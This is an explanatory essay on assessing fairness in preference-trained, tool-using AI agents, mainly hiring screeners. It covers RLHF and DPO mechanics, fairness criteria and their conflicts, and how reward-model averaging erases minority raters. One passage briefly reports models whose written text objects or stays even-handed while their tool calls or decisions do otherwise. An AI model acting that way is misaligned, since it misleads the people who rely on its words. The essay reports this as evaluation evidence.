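# Fairness and unequal outcomes in preference-trained and tool-using AI agents: how to assess them

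## How preference-trained agents work and whom they can treat unequally

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. Developers turn one into an assistant largely through preference learning, which trains the model on people's judgements of which of two responses is better. The assistant becomes an agent when developers connect it to outside software that lets it search, run tests or send messages during a task. Such agents can screen job applicants, sort patients by urgency, recommend loans and negotiate prices. Sex, race, age or disability may influence who gets an interview, a hospital bed, a loan or a discount.

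Suppose an employer receives 400 applications for a payroll clerk job. An agent screens them, passing some to a human recruiter and rejecting the rest. The agent acquired its leanings well before the employer bought it.

### How the agent is made

The agent starts as a base model, which developers train to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing, much of it from the web. A base model continues text rather than answering questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, prompted for the US president in 2006, names George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. At this stage, the model can learn whatever the text associates with a surname or a neighbourhood.

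Developers next fine-tune the base model on examples of good answers. A rater then reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. In the payroll case, the prompt might hold a job posting and a résumé, and the responses might be two assessments of the applicant, one of which treats a three-year employment gap as a warning sign. If raters mostly prefer that assessment, the preference enters the data, and people who stopped work to raise children or recover from an illness will be at a disadvantage.

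A separate reward model learns to predict the raters' choices and can then score any response, including ones no rater has read. Lambert reports that this step used 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method others followed. That is a small sample of human opinion for a model that scores responses throughout the rest of training. Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, point out that neither the preference data nor the standard fitting method explicitly accounts for fairness between groups.

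Last, the developers train the language model itself, which they now call the policy, to produce responses that earn high reward. They subtract a penalty as it strays from the model it started as, because the reward model is reliable only on text like the text it learned from. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out what perfect training of this kind would arrive at:

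new probability of a response ∝ starting probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. If the reward model scores two answers equally, the formula leaves the odds between them unchanged. So if the starting model tended to reject applicants from one neighbourhood, and no rater's choice bore on that, preference training leaves the tendency in place. Training can also amplify a small difference in reward. With β at 0.1, a reward difference of only 0.1 moves an even choice to about 73 to 27. These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, because real training approximates the formula and the units of reward are arbitrary.

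Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, inverts this relation and defines the reward by the policy's probabilities relative to the starting model's. Developers can then train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without fitting a separate reward model.

Preference learning is now one of several training stages. Lambert describes how a growing share of the computing goes to reinforcement learning, notably on problems where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics. A program cannot check whether an applicant deserves an interview, so training for such judgments probably still relies in large part on human preferences or another model's imitation of them.

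### From application to decision

A developer turns the trained model into an agent by running it in a loop. The surrounding software gives the model the job posting, one application and a list of tools. The model writes some reasoning, for example that the posting lists experience with payroll software and the résumé mentions none. It then issues a tool call, a structured request to outside software, for example to search a register of qualifications or to rate skills with a classifier. The surrounding software runs the call and adds the result to the model's input. The model reasons again, then either makes another call or ends with a decision to advance or reject the applicant, often with a score. The full record of steps, calls and results is the trajectory.

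Group membership can affect any of these steps. The agent might check one applicant's certificate and take another's on trust, or another company's classifier might give lower scores to people who write in a dialect. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) includes a condition in which the model may ask for one more piece of information before it decides, and compares how often the model does so across groups. It treats demanding more evidence from some people as a procedural disparity even when the decisions are the same.

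The design of the loop also affects which applicants pass. Gao and Jiang (2026), in *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, ran 600 constructed résumé-job pairs through two procedures built on the same models. In one, a single call read both documents and decided. In the other, an agent for the employer questioned an agent for the applicant, and fixed rules then determined the outcome. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the exchange passed 50 of 200 borderline applications, while the single call passed 8. The procedures also favored different applications. When Gao and Jiang lowered the single call's cutoff until both procedures passed equal numbers, the single call consistently passed 43 applications and the exchange 36, with only 24 on both lists. They ran no demographic comparison and did not establish which procedure picked better people. Still, their results show that testing a model in one loop does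 not establish how it will select applicants in another.

### Who can come off worse

Applicants are the obvious concern, since the agent makes decisions about them and they usually had no say in choosing it. But the agent can also treat the recruiter who operates it unfairly, for instance if it handles instructions badly in her second language. She is a user, as is a job seeker whose own agent writes his applications. The agent also deals with outside parties, such as a former manager it emails for a reference or a temp agency it negotiates a fee with, and it may bargain harder with some of them than with others. Unequal treatment can also affect the people whose judgements trained the agent. If most raters came from one country or one age group, the scoring reflects their idea of a good payroll clerk and gives little weight to other people's ideas.

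*Whose?*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on preference learning, divides the people involved a little differently, into direct users, affected parties, system designers and society at large. It counts those who supply the preference data as users. For agents, it is better to separate these two groups, because the raters behind a hiring agent may work on another continent and never use the product. *Whose?* also warns that an analysis confined to users can overlook harm to everyone else. In hiring, for example, recruiters may be delighted with an agent that rejects good applicants they never see.

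Unfairness in one role can lead to unfairness in another. *Whose?* gives the example of a system that learns mainly from one group and so serves that group better. That group then uses the system more, which provides more of its data to learn from. As this repeats, a 10 percent bias in sampling becomes a 40 percent gap in performance. The figures are illustrative, not measured.

### Unequal treatment and unequal outcomes

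An agent treats people unequally when it would have handled the same case differently if the person had belonged to another group. Outcomes are unequal when one group gets fewer favorable decisions, whatever the cause. Unequal treatment and unequal outcomes can each occur without the other.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, with identical work history, education and skills but different signals of gender and ethnicity. They had five models estimate a salary for each version, playing either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. In both roles, every model gave the male versions a higher average salary, by 0.98 to 2.82 percent. Part of that gap came from adjectives, such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones. With the wording held constant, a male name, title and pronouns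 still raised the estimate in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing a senior expert. This is unequal treatment, but it need not produce unequal outcomes. If a job has a fixed salary and the employer never looks at the estimate, the estimate doesn't affect anyone's interview or pay.

Conversely, outcomes can differ by race even when race is not an input to the scoring. The company pymetrics screens applicants by how they play online games, which carry no overt demographic information, and applies one scoring rule to everyone who seeks a given position. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained the company's records of 4 million real applications. In 10.62 percent of the positions they could examine, Black applicants fell far enough behind the most favoured group to count as adversely affected under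 US guidelines.

The distinction is less clear when the input contains many hints about ethnicity or gender. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) took 100 neutral résumés without names, set in Singapore, and varied only details such as languages, hobbies and volunteering. The 18 models they tested could infer ethnicity and gender from these details, and favoured the markers associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. A model that marks down a hobby could be applying one rule to everybody or reacting to ethnicity, and deleting the names does not settle which.

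Three measures recur in this work:

- The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who get the favourable decision. If 60 of 200 men and 45 of 200 women advance, the rates are 30 and 22.5 percent.
- The selection-rate ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most favoured group, here 22.5 ÷ 30 = 0.75.
- The flip rate is the share of matched cases, alike except for a signal of group membership, in which changing the signal changes the decision.

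Selection rates measure outcomes and the flip rate measures treatment, so a single test can show a difference in treatment without a difference in outcomes. Suppose an agent judges 100 pairs of matched résumés, and in 12 pairs it selects only one of the two résumés, the woman's in six and the man's in six. The flip rate is 12 percent, but the selection-rate ratio is 1. Some of the 12 splits may be noise, since a model can give different answers to the same input. Whether outcomes or treatment should be equal is partly a question of values, and the formal criteria for fairness conflict with one another.

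### Why even-handed text is not enough

A current model asked whether women make worse payroll clerks will almost certainly say no. Preference training is well suited to producing that answer, because any rater can see that saying yes would be offensive. But a rater comparing one pair of responses cannot detect that an agent rejects women five percentage points more often than men. Such a gap appears only across hundreds of decisions, each of which may look reasonable alone.

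Cutoffs make this worse. If the agent scores applicants out of 100 and advances those at 70 or above, a one-point deduction will hardly show in a written assessment and won't affect somebody at 85, but it will screen out everybody who would otherwise have scored exactly 70. Morla and colleagues call it masking when a model's text is even-handed but its actions are not.

The most-quoted demonstration, *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Li, Shirado and Das, 2025), is good evidence that direct questions can miss a bias, but poor evidence about how a hiring agent behaves. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, showed significant bias in 1 of 12 combinations of group and scenario when asked questions about social groups. When the same model played characters from those groups and chose what they would do, the differences were significant in 11 of 12. But the characters were simulated citizens deciding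 whether to flee a flood or join a protest, and the model was not judging applicants. In the flood scenario, the gender and race differences also disappeared when the characters had no backstory tailored to the situation.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) documents decisions on hiring, loans and university admissions that shifted with gender or race while the model's written reasoning mentioned neither, so reading an agent's reasons can't replace comparing its decisions. Safety tests have found a more direct mismatch between text and action. In *Lumen-bench* (2026), when models made a substantive tool call on a harmful request, they also refused or objected in their text in 8.57 percent of cases.

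A model's text can also show more bias than its decisions. The models in *Can AI Judge You* (2026) favoured some castes and sorted jobs by gender when asked to invent names for people in various occupations, but on average they showed little or no difference between groups when they matched candidates to a clear job description. Other recent studies of hiring decisions also found small effects. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair* (2026), changing an applicant's demographic details altered shortlists about as much as running the model again, and less than that for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Morla and colleagues detected a group effect in some of their hiring tests, but it was under a third of the standard deviation of the model's own noise, and white men's names got the lowest scores. Tests of current models will therefore often fail to find a large bias in the traditional direction.

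### Why small skews still matter

If a group's applicants advance one percentage point less often than they should, a recruiter who handles 300 of them a year wrongly turns away three, and a model that handles a million wrongly turns away 10,000. This comparison somewhat overstates the model's effect, because the thousands of recruiters it replaces would have made mistakes too. The larger change is that a shared model applies the same bias for every employer who uses it. Recruiters' biases differ, so they partly cancel out, and one recruiter may advance an applicant whom another rejected.

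In the pymetrics records, Bommasani and colleagues found that 4 percent of people who applied to ten positions were rejected from all ten, more than independent decisions would produce given how selective each position was. They made the same calculation for an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, and the blanket rejections matched what independent decisions would produce. The two datasets differ in the kinds of job and in what counted as success, so the contrast is suggestive but not a clean test of shared screening.

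Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that the worry about exclusion is overdone. If the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed, the same number of people end up without a job whether or not firms share an algorithm, because the runner-up at one firm is the top remaining candidate at the next. This is right about jobs, but Bommasani and colleagues counted screening recommendations. The fairness problem also remains, because a skew in the shared ranking still affects who goes without a job. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared algorithm with an extreme bias would shut out a whole group, while a mixture of differently biased algorithms might not. They add that such a bias may be easier to detect and remove when outcomes depend on one ranking than when they depend on ninety.

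## Deciding what should be equal

Whether a screening agent is fair depends on what the assessor thinks should be equal: the treatment of similar applicants, the share of each group that advances, or the rate of mistakes about each group. Researchers have written formulas for all three, and an agent can satisfy one while badly failing another on the same 400 applications. The assessor should therefore choose a standard before testing the agent, to avoid being tempted to pick whichever one it meets.

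Most of the formulas use only three symbols. A is the applicant's group. Ŷ is the agent's decision, 1 for advancing the applicant and 0 for rejecting her. Y is the fact the decision should track, 1 if she would do the payroll job well and 0 if she would not. P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the probability that the agent advances an applicant from group a.

### Standards for individuals

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from the principle that similar people should get similar treatment. For any two applicants x and x′, they require

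D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′)

M(x) stands for the agent's probabilities of advancing and rejecting x. D is the distance between two people's sets of probabilities. For a yes-or-no decision, D can be the gap between their chances of advancing. The function d measures how much the two people differ for this job, from 0 to 1. If d is 0.05 for two payroll clerks, and over many runs the agent advances one 70 percent of the time and the other 60 percent, the gap of 0.10 is larger than d and the agent breaks the rule. The definition suits language models, whose answers vary from run to run.

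The hard part is choosing d, because somebody has to decide whether a three-year employment gap makes two clerks different, and by how much. Dwork and colleagues call this one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. They want the measure to be public and open to revision, and they imagine a regulator imposing it or a civil rights organisation proposing it. The rule also sets no standard of competence, since an agent that advances everybody with probability 0.3 satisfies it.

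Counterfactual fairness compares each applicant with herself. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, require that

P(Ŷ with A set to a = 1 | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ with A set to a′ = 1 | X = x, A = a)

where X is the rest of the application. Setting A to a′ means imagining that she had belonged to the other group, and letting everything that group membership influences change too. Their example is a car insurer. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but drive no worse than anyone else. If the insurer prices by colour alone, it overcharges them without ever looking at race. In a simple linear model, adding race to the calculation removes the overcharge, so leaving race out is what makes the price unfair.

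This comparison is more demanding than the flip rate. Swapping the name on a résumé leaves the school, career and hobbies unchanged, but a woman who had been a man might never have had her employment gap. Matched résumés therefore test only the effect of the signal, such as the name. Testing the full definition requires a causal model of how sex shapes a career, and people will disagree about that model. The simplest way to meet the definition is to use only facts that group membership does not influence, but a résumé may contain very few of them.

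### Standards for groups

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates, or in other words a selection-rate ratio of 1:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, repeat two objections to parity. The first is that an agent could advance the good clerks in one group and random people in the other, and still pass as long as the percentages matched. This could happen without malice if the agent had learned little about the second group. The second is that when the groups contain different shares of good clerks, even an agent that never makes a mistake would fail the parity test.

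Their alternative is equalized odds, which compares people whose true suitability is the same:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

With y = 1, this equalises the true positive rate (TPR), the share of good clerks who advance. With y = 0, it equalises the false positive rate (FPR), the share of poor clerks who advance. Hardt and colleagues use the term "equal opportunity" for the weaker version that covers only y = 1. In lending, it means that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group.

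Equal predictive value reverses the condition. Among the people whom the agent advances, the same share should turn out well in each group:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 1)

This share is the positive predictive value (PPV). Calibration is a related idea that applies to scores. Among applicants with any given score, such as 70, the same share of each group should turn out to be good clerks. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, points out that a calibrated score can still give unequal predictive values at a particular cutoff, because the groups may be spread differently over the scores above it.

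### Why the standards conflict

Suppose the 400 applicants form two groups of 200. The first contains 100 good clerks and the second 40, so the base rates p are 0.5 and 0.2. In each group, the agent advances 80 percent of the good clerks, and 80 percent of the people it advances are good. It therefore advances 80 good clerks and 20 of the 100 poor ones in the first group, and 32 good clerks and 8 of the 160 poor ones in the second. The true positive rates and predictive values are equal, but the false positive rates are 0.20 and 0.05, so a poor clerk in the first group is four times as likely to advance as one in the second.

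No adjustment to the agent can remove this difference while the other two rates and the base rates stay where they are, because Chouldechova shows that the four quantities obey

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The formula comes from counting clerks. Good clerks who advance make up a share p × TPR of the group, and for each of them, (1 − PPV)/PPV poor clerks advance. Multiplying these two quantities and dividing by 1 − p, the share of poor clerks in the group, gives the false positive rate (FPR). If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different p, their FPRs must differ, unless no poor clerk advances.

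Raising the second group's false positive rate to 0.20 would mean advancing 32 poor clerks along with the 32 good ones, which would lower the predictive value to 0.5. Recruiters would soon notice that half of the candidates advanced from that group are poor clerks, compared with a fifth from the other, and would have a reason to discount the agent's recommendations by group. The agent also fails demographic parity, since it advances 100 people from the first group and 40 from the second. Advancing 100 from each would bring in at least 60 poor clerks from the second group.

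The best-known case is COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk label. The tool's developer replied that Black and white defendants with that label were about equally likely to reoffend. Both claims were correct. In the Florida data that Chouldechova analysed, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended, so a label with the same predictive value for both groups had to produce different error rates.

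*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores. Its three conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score for the truly suitable members of both groups, and the same average score for the unsuitable ones. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. The theorem covers any method of scoring, so replacing the agent with human recruiters doesn't help. Relaxing the conditions doesn't help much either. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows that calibration is compatible with equality in a single error measure, such as the false negative rate, but that meeting both does no better than randomising some of an existing model's predictions.

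The conflict matters more when the gap in base rates is larger. If the base rates were 0.50 and 0.45 instead of 0.50 and 0.20, the false positive rates would be 0.20 and 0.16, a difference many employers could accept. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that the three conditions can nearly hold when the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. An assessor should put the actual numbers into the formula before treating the conflict as serious.

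The base rates may be wrong. An employer's record of which clerks were good probably consists of managers' ratings. If managers underrate one group, its base rate will look lower than it is, and an agent can satisfy equalized odds on those ratings while reproducing the managers' prejudice.

### Equal treatment or equal outcomes

The theorems don't determine which standard to give up. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML*, a 2018 paper, shows that demographic parity, equalized odds, equal accuracy and equal predictive value are all special cases of economists' models of equality of opportunity. Broadly, people who accept that ideal still disagree about which characteristics should make no difference to a person's prospects. In public debate the disagreement is usually blunter. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, describes it as a choice between treating individuals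 alike whatever their group and treating them differently to bring group outcomes closer together.

The best argument for identical treatment is that any other rule passes over somebody with better prospects for somebody with worse. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) makes this argument by weighing benefits against harms. If preventing a crime does twice as much good as detaining a defendant does harm, a court should detain people whose risk is at least 50 percent. Likewise, if an interview costs £200 and finding a good clerk is worth £1,000, the employer should interview everyone with at least a 20 percent chance of being a good clerk. Neither calculation uses group membership. Raising the cutoff for one group and lowering it for another would mean rejecting someone with a 24 percent chance and interviewing someone with a 16 percent chance, which would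 be hard to justify to the first applicant.

This argument supports using one cutoff, but not ignoring group membership. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five. A court that applied one cutoff to these scores would detain women while releasing men who were more dangerous. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women for this reason. "Treat everyone identically" can therefore mean using the same inputs for everyone or applying the same threshold to each person's actual likelihood of the outcome. When a fact predicts different things in different groups, the assessor has to choose between these two meanings.

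A common cutoff can also be unfair if the estimate behind it is poor. A bank could estimate risk from neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history. If two racial groups default equally often within each neighbourhood, the score is calibrated by race, yet the bank turns away creditworthy people because of where they live. Calibration still has the strongest claim of the group criteria to be a real requirement of fairness. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) disputes this, arguing that calibration cannot guarantee that a score means the same thing for everyone in the morally relevant sense. The difficulty is the reference class problem. Everyone belongs to many groups, and a score calibrated for women and for men can be badly off for women over fifty.

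People who want to correct outcomes object that fairness should not be judged from a single decision. Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, gives the example of a college that judges all applicants by the same grades and test scores. If some of them had much worse schools because of their race, this standard carries that inequality forward even if it is perfectly accurate. Suppose the second group in the payroll example has fewer good clerks because its schools taught no bookkeeping and local firms gave their internships to other people. An accurate agent then rejects applicants who have already missed out on training and experience, and the rejection weakens their next application.

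Kusner and colleagues formalize this objection. If an unfair world makes one group more likely to default on loans, then even a perfect prediction of default is not counterfactually fair, and the lender should predict only from factors that group membership did not cause. By construction, the new target has the same base rate in both groups, so the conflict between the group standards disappears. But the result depends on the accuracy of the causal model. A practical objection is that the employer needs someone who can run the payroll now, and an applicant who never learned bookkeeping cannot do that, however unjust the reason.

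Green recommends reducing the disparities that feed into the decision and the harm to people who lose out, rather than trying to resolve the conflict within the decision formula. In hiring, that might mean paid training places and a real chance to reapply. This is more promising than adjusting cutoffs, because closer base rates reduce the conflict and lower stakes make what remains less damaging. I don't think it avoids the conflict entirely, because someone still has to screen this month's applicants.

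Both of these positions are about comparisons between people. A third option is to look at how well off people end up, and to give extra weight to those who end up worst off. Suppose a triage agent recognises 90 percent of urgent cases among men and 70 percent among women. Making it miss more urgent cases among men until both rates are 70 percent would satisfy equal opportunity, but it would help no woman and leave more men untreated. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down, and argue that many fairness methods do it because they measure only gaps between groups. They propose minimum rates instead, such as requiring the agent to recognise at least 85 percent of urgent cases in every group.

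Reuel and Ma (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula that expresses the same priority:

W = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here v₁ is the result for the worst-off group, v₂ the result for the next, and so on. If the weights decrease from w₁ onwards, a gain counts for more the worse off its recipient is. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, detection rates of 90 and 70 percent score 76.7, and levelling down to 70 and 70 scores only 70. Rates of 85 and 75 score 78.3, so shifting some attention to women raises the score even though the total is unchanged. Putting all the weight on v₁ gives the max-min rule, under which only the worst-off group counts.

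This approach deals with levelling down better than any of the parity standards, but somebody has to choose the weights and put missed diagnoses or lost interviews on a common scale. It also can't avoid trade-offs between groups when supply is fixed. If the employer has 20 interview slots, giving one group more of them leaves fewer for another.

Since people will go on disagreeing about weights, similarity and history, there is a good case for asking who sets the rules. If no standard can satisfy everyone, people should at least be able to see, contest and help write the one they live under. A rejected applicant has a legitimate complaint if nobody will tell her the criteria or correct a mistake in her file, even if the rejection was right. *Whose?* lists several ways to settle such questions, including designers' discretion, users' control, design work with the people affected, regulation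 and professional standards. Leaving the decision to designers or users gives rejected applicants no voice. With consultation, a majority can agree to a rule that treats a minority badly, so it works better as an addition to a measurable standard than as a replacement.

### When treating groups alike is the mistake

Applying a rule equally to everyone is sometimes wrong. Suppose a clothing shop forbids its staff to wear anything on their heads. An agent that applies the rule evenly will reject both an applicant who wears a hijab and one who insists on a baseball cap. Rejecting the first is wrong because US law requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for religious practice. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) collected many cases that call for different treatment in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*. For instance, a synagogue may restrict its search for an executive director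 by religion, and members of a persecuted faith may have a stronger claim to asylum than their neighbours.

They built eight sets of 2,000 questions each. In half of each set the right answer distinguishes between groups, and in the other half it does not. They then computed two scores:

- DiffAware is the share of the questions calling for a distinction on which the model draws the right one.
- CtxtAware is the number of right distinctions divided by that number plus the distinctions drawn where none was called for.

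A model that draws 700 of the 1,000 distinctions it should, along with 300 needless ones, scores 0.7 on both DiffAware and CtxtAware. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemma-2 9b scored at least 0.95 on popular fairness tests, but rarely above 0.75 on these measures. Instructing models to be unbiased lowered DiffAware in nearly every case. After such an instruction, one model denied that women were overrepresented in an occupation, though it had correctly said so before. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware.

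The models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The problem with the tests is more lasting. Of the 37 earlier fairness benchmarks that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 32 counted any difference between groups as a fault. Some of Wang and colleagues' own questions depend on contestable values, such as whether employers should make a greater effort to recruit underrepresented groups, and an assessor who disagrees can leave those questions out. It still helps to list the group signals that ought to change the decision before computing a flip rate, because a rate of zero is a failure in those cases.

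### Whether a general-purpose model can be fair

All of these standards assume a known task. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that a general-purpose language model cannot meet them across all its uses. Group standards compare rates within a population, but a model that serves recruiters in Leeds and clinics in Lagos has no single population. For every task, similar treatment requires a measure of similarity and counterfactual fairness requires a causal model. Hiding group membership from the model won't work either, because its training text is full of information about it.

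Removing information to suit one use can also damage another. A lender may want a model with no information about an applicant's sex, while a doctor needs one that takes sex and pregnancy into account. Combinations of groups, populations and uses multiply much faster than anyone can test them.

For agents, their most important point is that a system built from fair components can still be unfair. Suppose applicants must pass both a skills classifier and a reference check, and each tool passes half of each group. If the same people pass both checks in one group, half of that group gets through. If the results are unrelated in the other group, only a quarter of that group does. Each tool has a selection-rate ratio of 1, but the agent that uses both has a ratio of 0.5.

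The argument is persuasive against a developer who advertises a model as fair in general, but much weaker against an assessment of one deployment. An employer who screens payroll clerks knows the job, the applicants and the decision, and can choose a standard and measure the whole agent against it. Anthis and colleagues recommend evaluation in specific contexts. They acknowledge that they did not develop their argument mathematically or work out how far a real system could partly satisfy the standards. Results from one deployment are limited, however, because a pass for payroll clerks is weak evidence that the agent would screen nurses fairly. The group standards also still conflict within a single deployment.

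### Matching the standard to the task

A sensible choice of what to equalise depends on who is harmed by each kind of mistake. In hiring, a good applicant who is rejected bears most of the harm, so the true positive rate is the natural thing to equalise. In lending, a borrower who gets a loan she cannot repay also suffers, through fees and damaged credit, so an accurate estimate of repayment protects both her and the bank. In triage, the worst mistake is to miss an urgent case, and improving detection for one group need not harm another.

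Negotiation usually has no true answer Y, and without one, equalized odds and equal predictive value have no meaning. An agent that bargains for one side doesn't have to give the other side an equal share of the gains, but it should make the same offer to people in the same position. An agent that divides gains among several parties it serves can use a formula described by Reuel and Ma and maximise the sum of x^(1−α)/(1−α) over the parties' gains x. Setting α to 0 maximises the total, and very large values approach the max-min rule. At α = 1 the logarithm of x replaces the fraction, so doubling a small gain counts for as much as doubling a large one.

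The table gives starting points. Local law may rule some of them out, and an employer with good reasons could choose differently.

| Task | Standard to start from | What to measure | Main way it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Equal opportunity, plus similar treatment of similar applicants | Share of good applicants in each group who advance; flip rate | Employers rarely learn how rejected applicants would have done |
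| Triage | A minimum detection rate for every group, with extra weight on the worst served | Share of urgent cases missed in each group | Ignoring sex or pregnancy where it matters medically |
| Lending | One cutoff on an accurate, calibrated estimate of repayment | Repayment rate at each score, by group | Coarse inputs such as neighbourhood can hide discrimination |
| Negotiation for one side | The same offer to people in the same position | Prices and concessions in matched cases | People may differ in bargaining position for unfair reasons |
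| Dividing gains among several users | Welfare with extra weight on the worst off | Each party's gain, and the lowest gain | The result depends on the chosen weights |
| Questions about law or benefits | Distinguishing between groups only where the facts or rules require it | DiffAware and CtxtAware | Some of the "right" answers rest on disputed values |

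## Testing the preference data and the reward model

Preference training can make a hiring agent unfair even if every rater is honest and the software works as designed, because it turns many people's judgements into one score. An assessor with access to the developer's data can test for this before the agent screens any applicants. Most employers lack that access, so they have to ask the vendor to run the tests or test only the agent's decisions.

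### How averaging can erase a minority

In the earlier example of the applicant with a three-year employment gap, response A treats the gap as a warning sign, and response B gives it no weight. Seventy percent of raters prefer A and 30 percent prefer B.

Developers usually fit the reward model with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It converts the difference between two rewards, r(A) and r(B), into A's chance of winning:

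P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

Equal rewards give each response an even chance, and a lead of 1 gives A a 73 percent chance. Fitting means finding the rewards that make the raters' recorded choices most probable. With two responses and plenty of raters, the best fit reproduces the vote, so

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3) = 0.85

Ideal preference training then multiplies the starting model's odds between the two responses by exp(0.85 ÷ β), where β is again the strength of the penalty for straying from the starting model. If the starting model is equally likely to write either response and β is 1, the trained policy writes A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, matching the raters' votes. If β is 0.1, the same votes produce odds of (0.7 ÷ 0.3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1, and B's share falls to about 0.02 percent. Developers choose β mainly to keep the model's text sensible, but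 the choice also determines whether the model still expresses a view held by nearly a third of raters.

Sometimes an agent should drop the minority answer altogether. If 30 percent of raters preferred a response with a wrong date in it, the agent shouldn't write that response 30 percent of the time. But the fitted reward model looks the same whatever the reason for the split. In a 70 to 30 vote for A over B, every rater could lean slightly towards A and pick it seven times in ten, in which case losing B does little harm to anyone. Or the raters could form two groups, the smaller of which never gets the answer it prefers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information hidden context, meaning something that affects the raters' choices but is not given to the reward model, such as who the rater is.

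A small simulation shows how poorly a single reward model can predict the choices of raters with different preferences. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) programmed 60 artificial raters to favour concise, detailed or technical answers. The reward model matched one group's choices 56.2 percent of the time and the other two groups' only 40 to 41 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. Real raters are unlikely to fall into such distinct groups.

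### What a vote leaves out

A vote also says nothing about how much is at stake for the voter. Suppose that choosing A over B makes 60 percent of people better off by 1 unit and 40 percent worse off by 10, and that everyone votes for whatever suits them. A wins, with a fitted reward gap of ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 0.41, and with β at 0.1 the policy writes A 98 percent of the time. Yet average welfare changes by

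0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4

Siththaranjan and colleagues give another, more concrete hypothetical example. A company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and would rather read about things other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This spares most users a minor annoyance but leaves poorer students without information they need to pay for college.

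There are reasons to ignore intensity. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. If a few raters felt strongly that the agent should reject immigrants, a method that weighed strength of feeling would give them extra influence. There is also no agreed scale for comparing one person's loss with another's. An assessor therefore can't expect to measure a figure like −3.4 directly, but can ask whether a group with few votes would lose a lot from the winning response.

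### Why the choice of responses matters

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when a reward model learns from pairwise votes on more than two responses, it ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. They assume unlimited data, a reward model flexible enough to give any response any score, and comparisons that cover all pairs equally.

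Borda count can rank one response first even when a majority of raters prefer another. For example, raters might also compare a response C, which ignores the employment gap like B but is carelessly written. If 60 percent of raters rank the three A, B, C and 40 percent rank them B, C, A, then B gets the highest Borda score.

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda score |
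|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

B now gets the highest reward, although 60 percent of raters prefer A to B. Without C in the data, A wins. The developer's choice of which responses to show raters can therefore determine which one wins. Here that choice favours the minority, but in other cases it can work against them. Raters can also change the result by misreporting their preferences. If A's supporters pretend to prefer C to B, B's score drops to 0.4 and A wins. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but an interest group might if its members' feedback is used in training.

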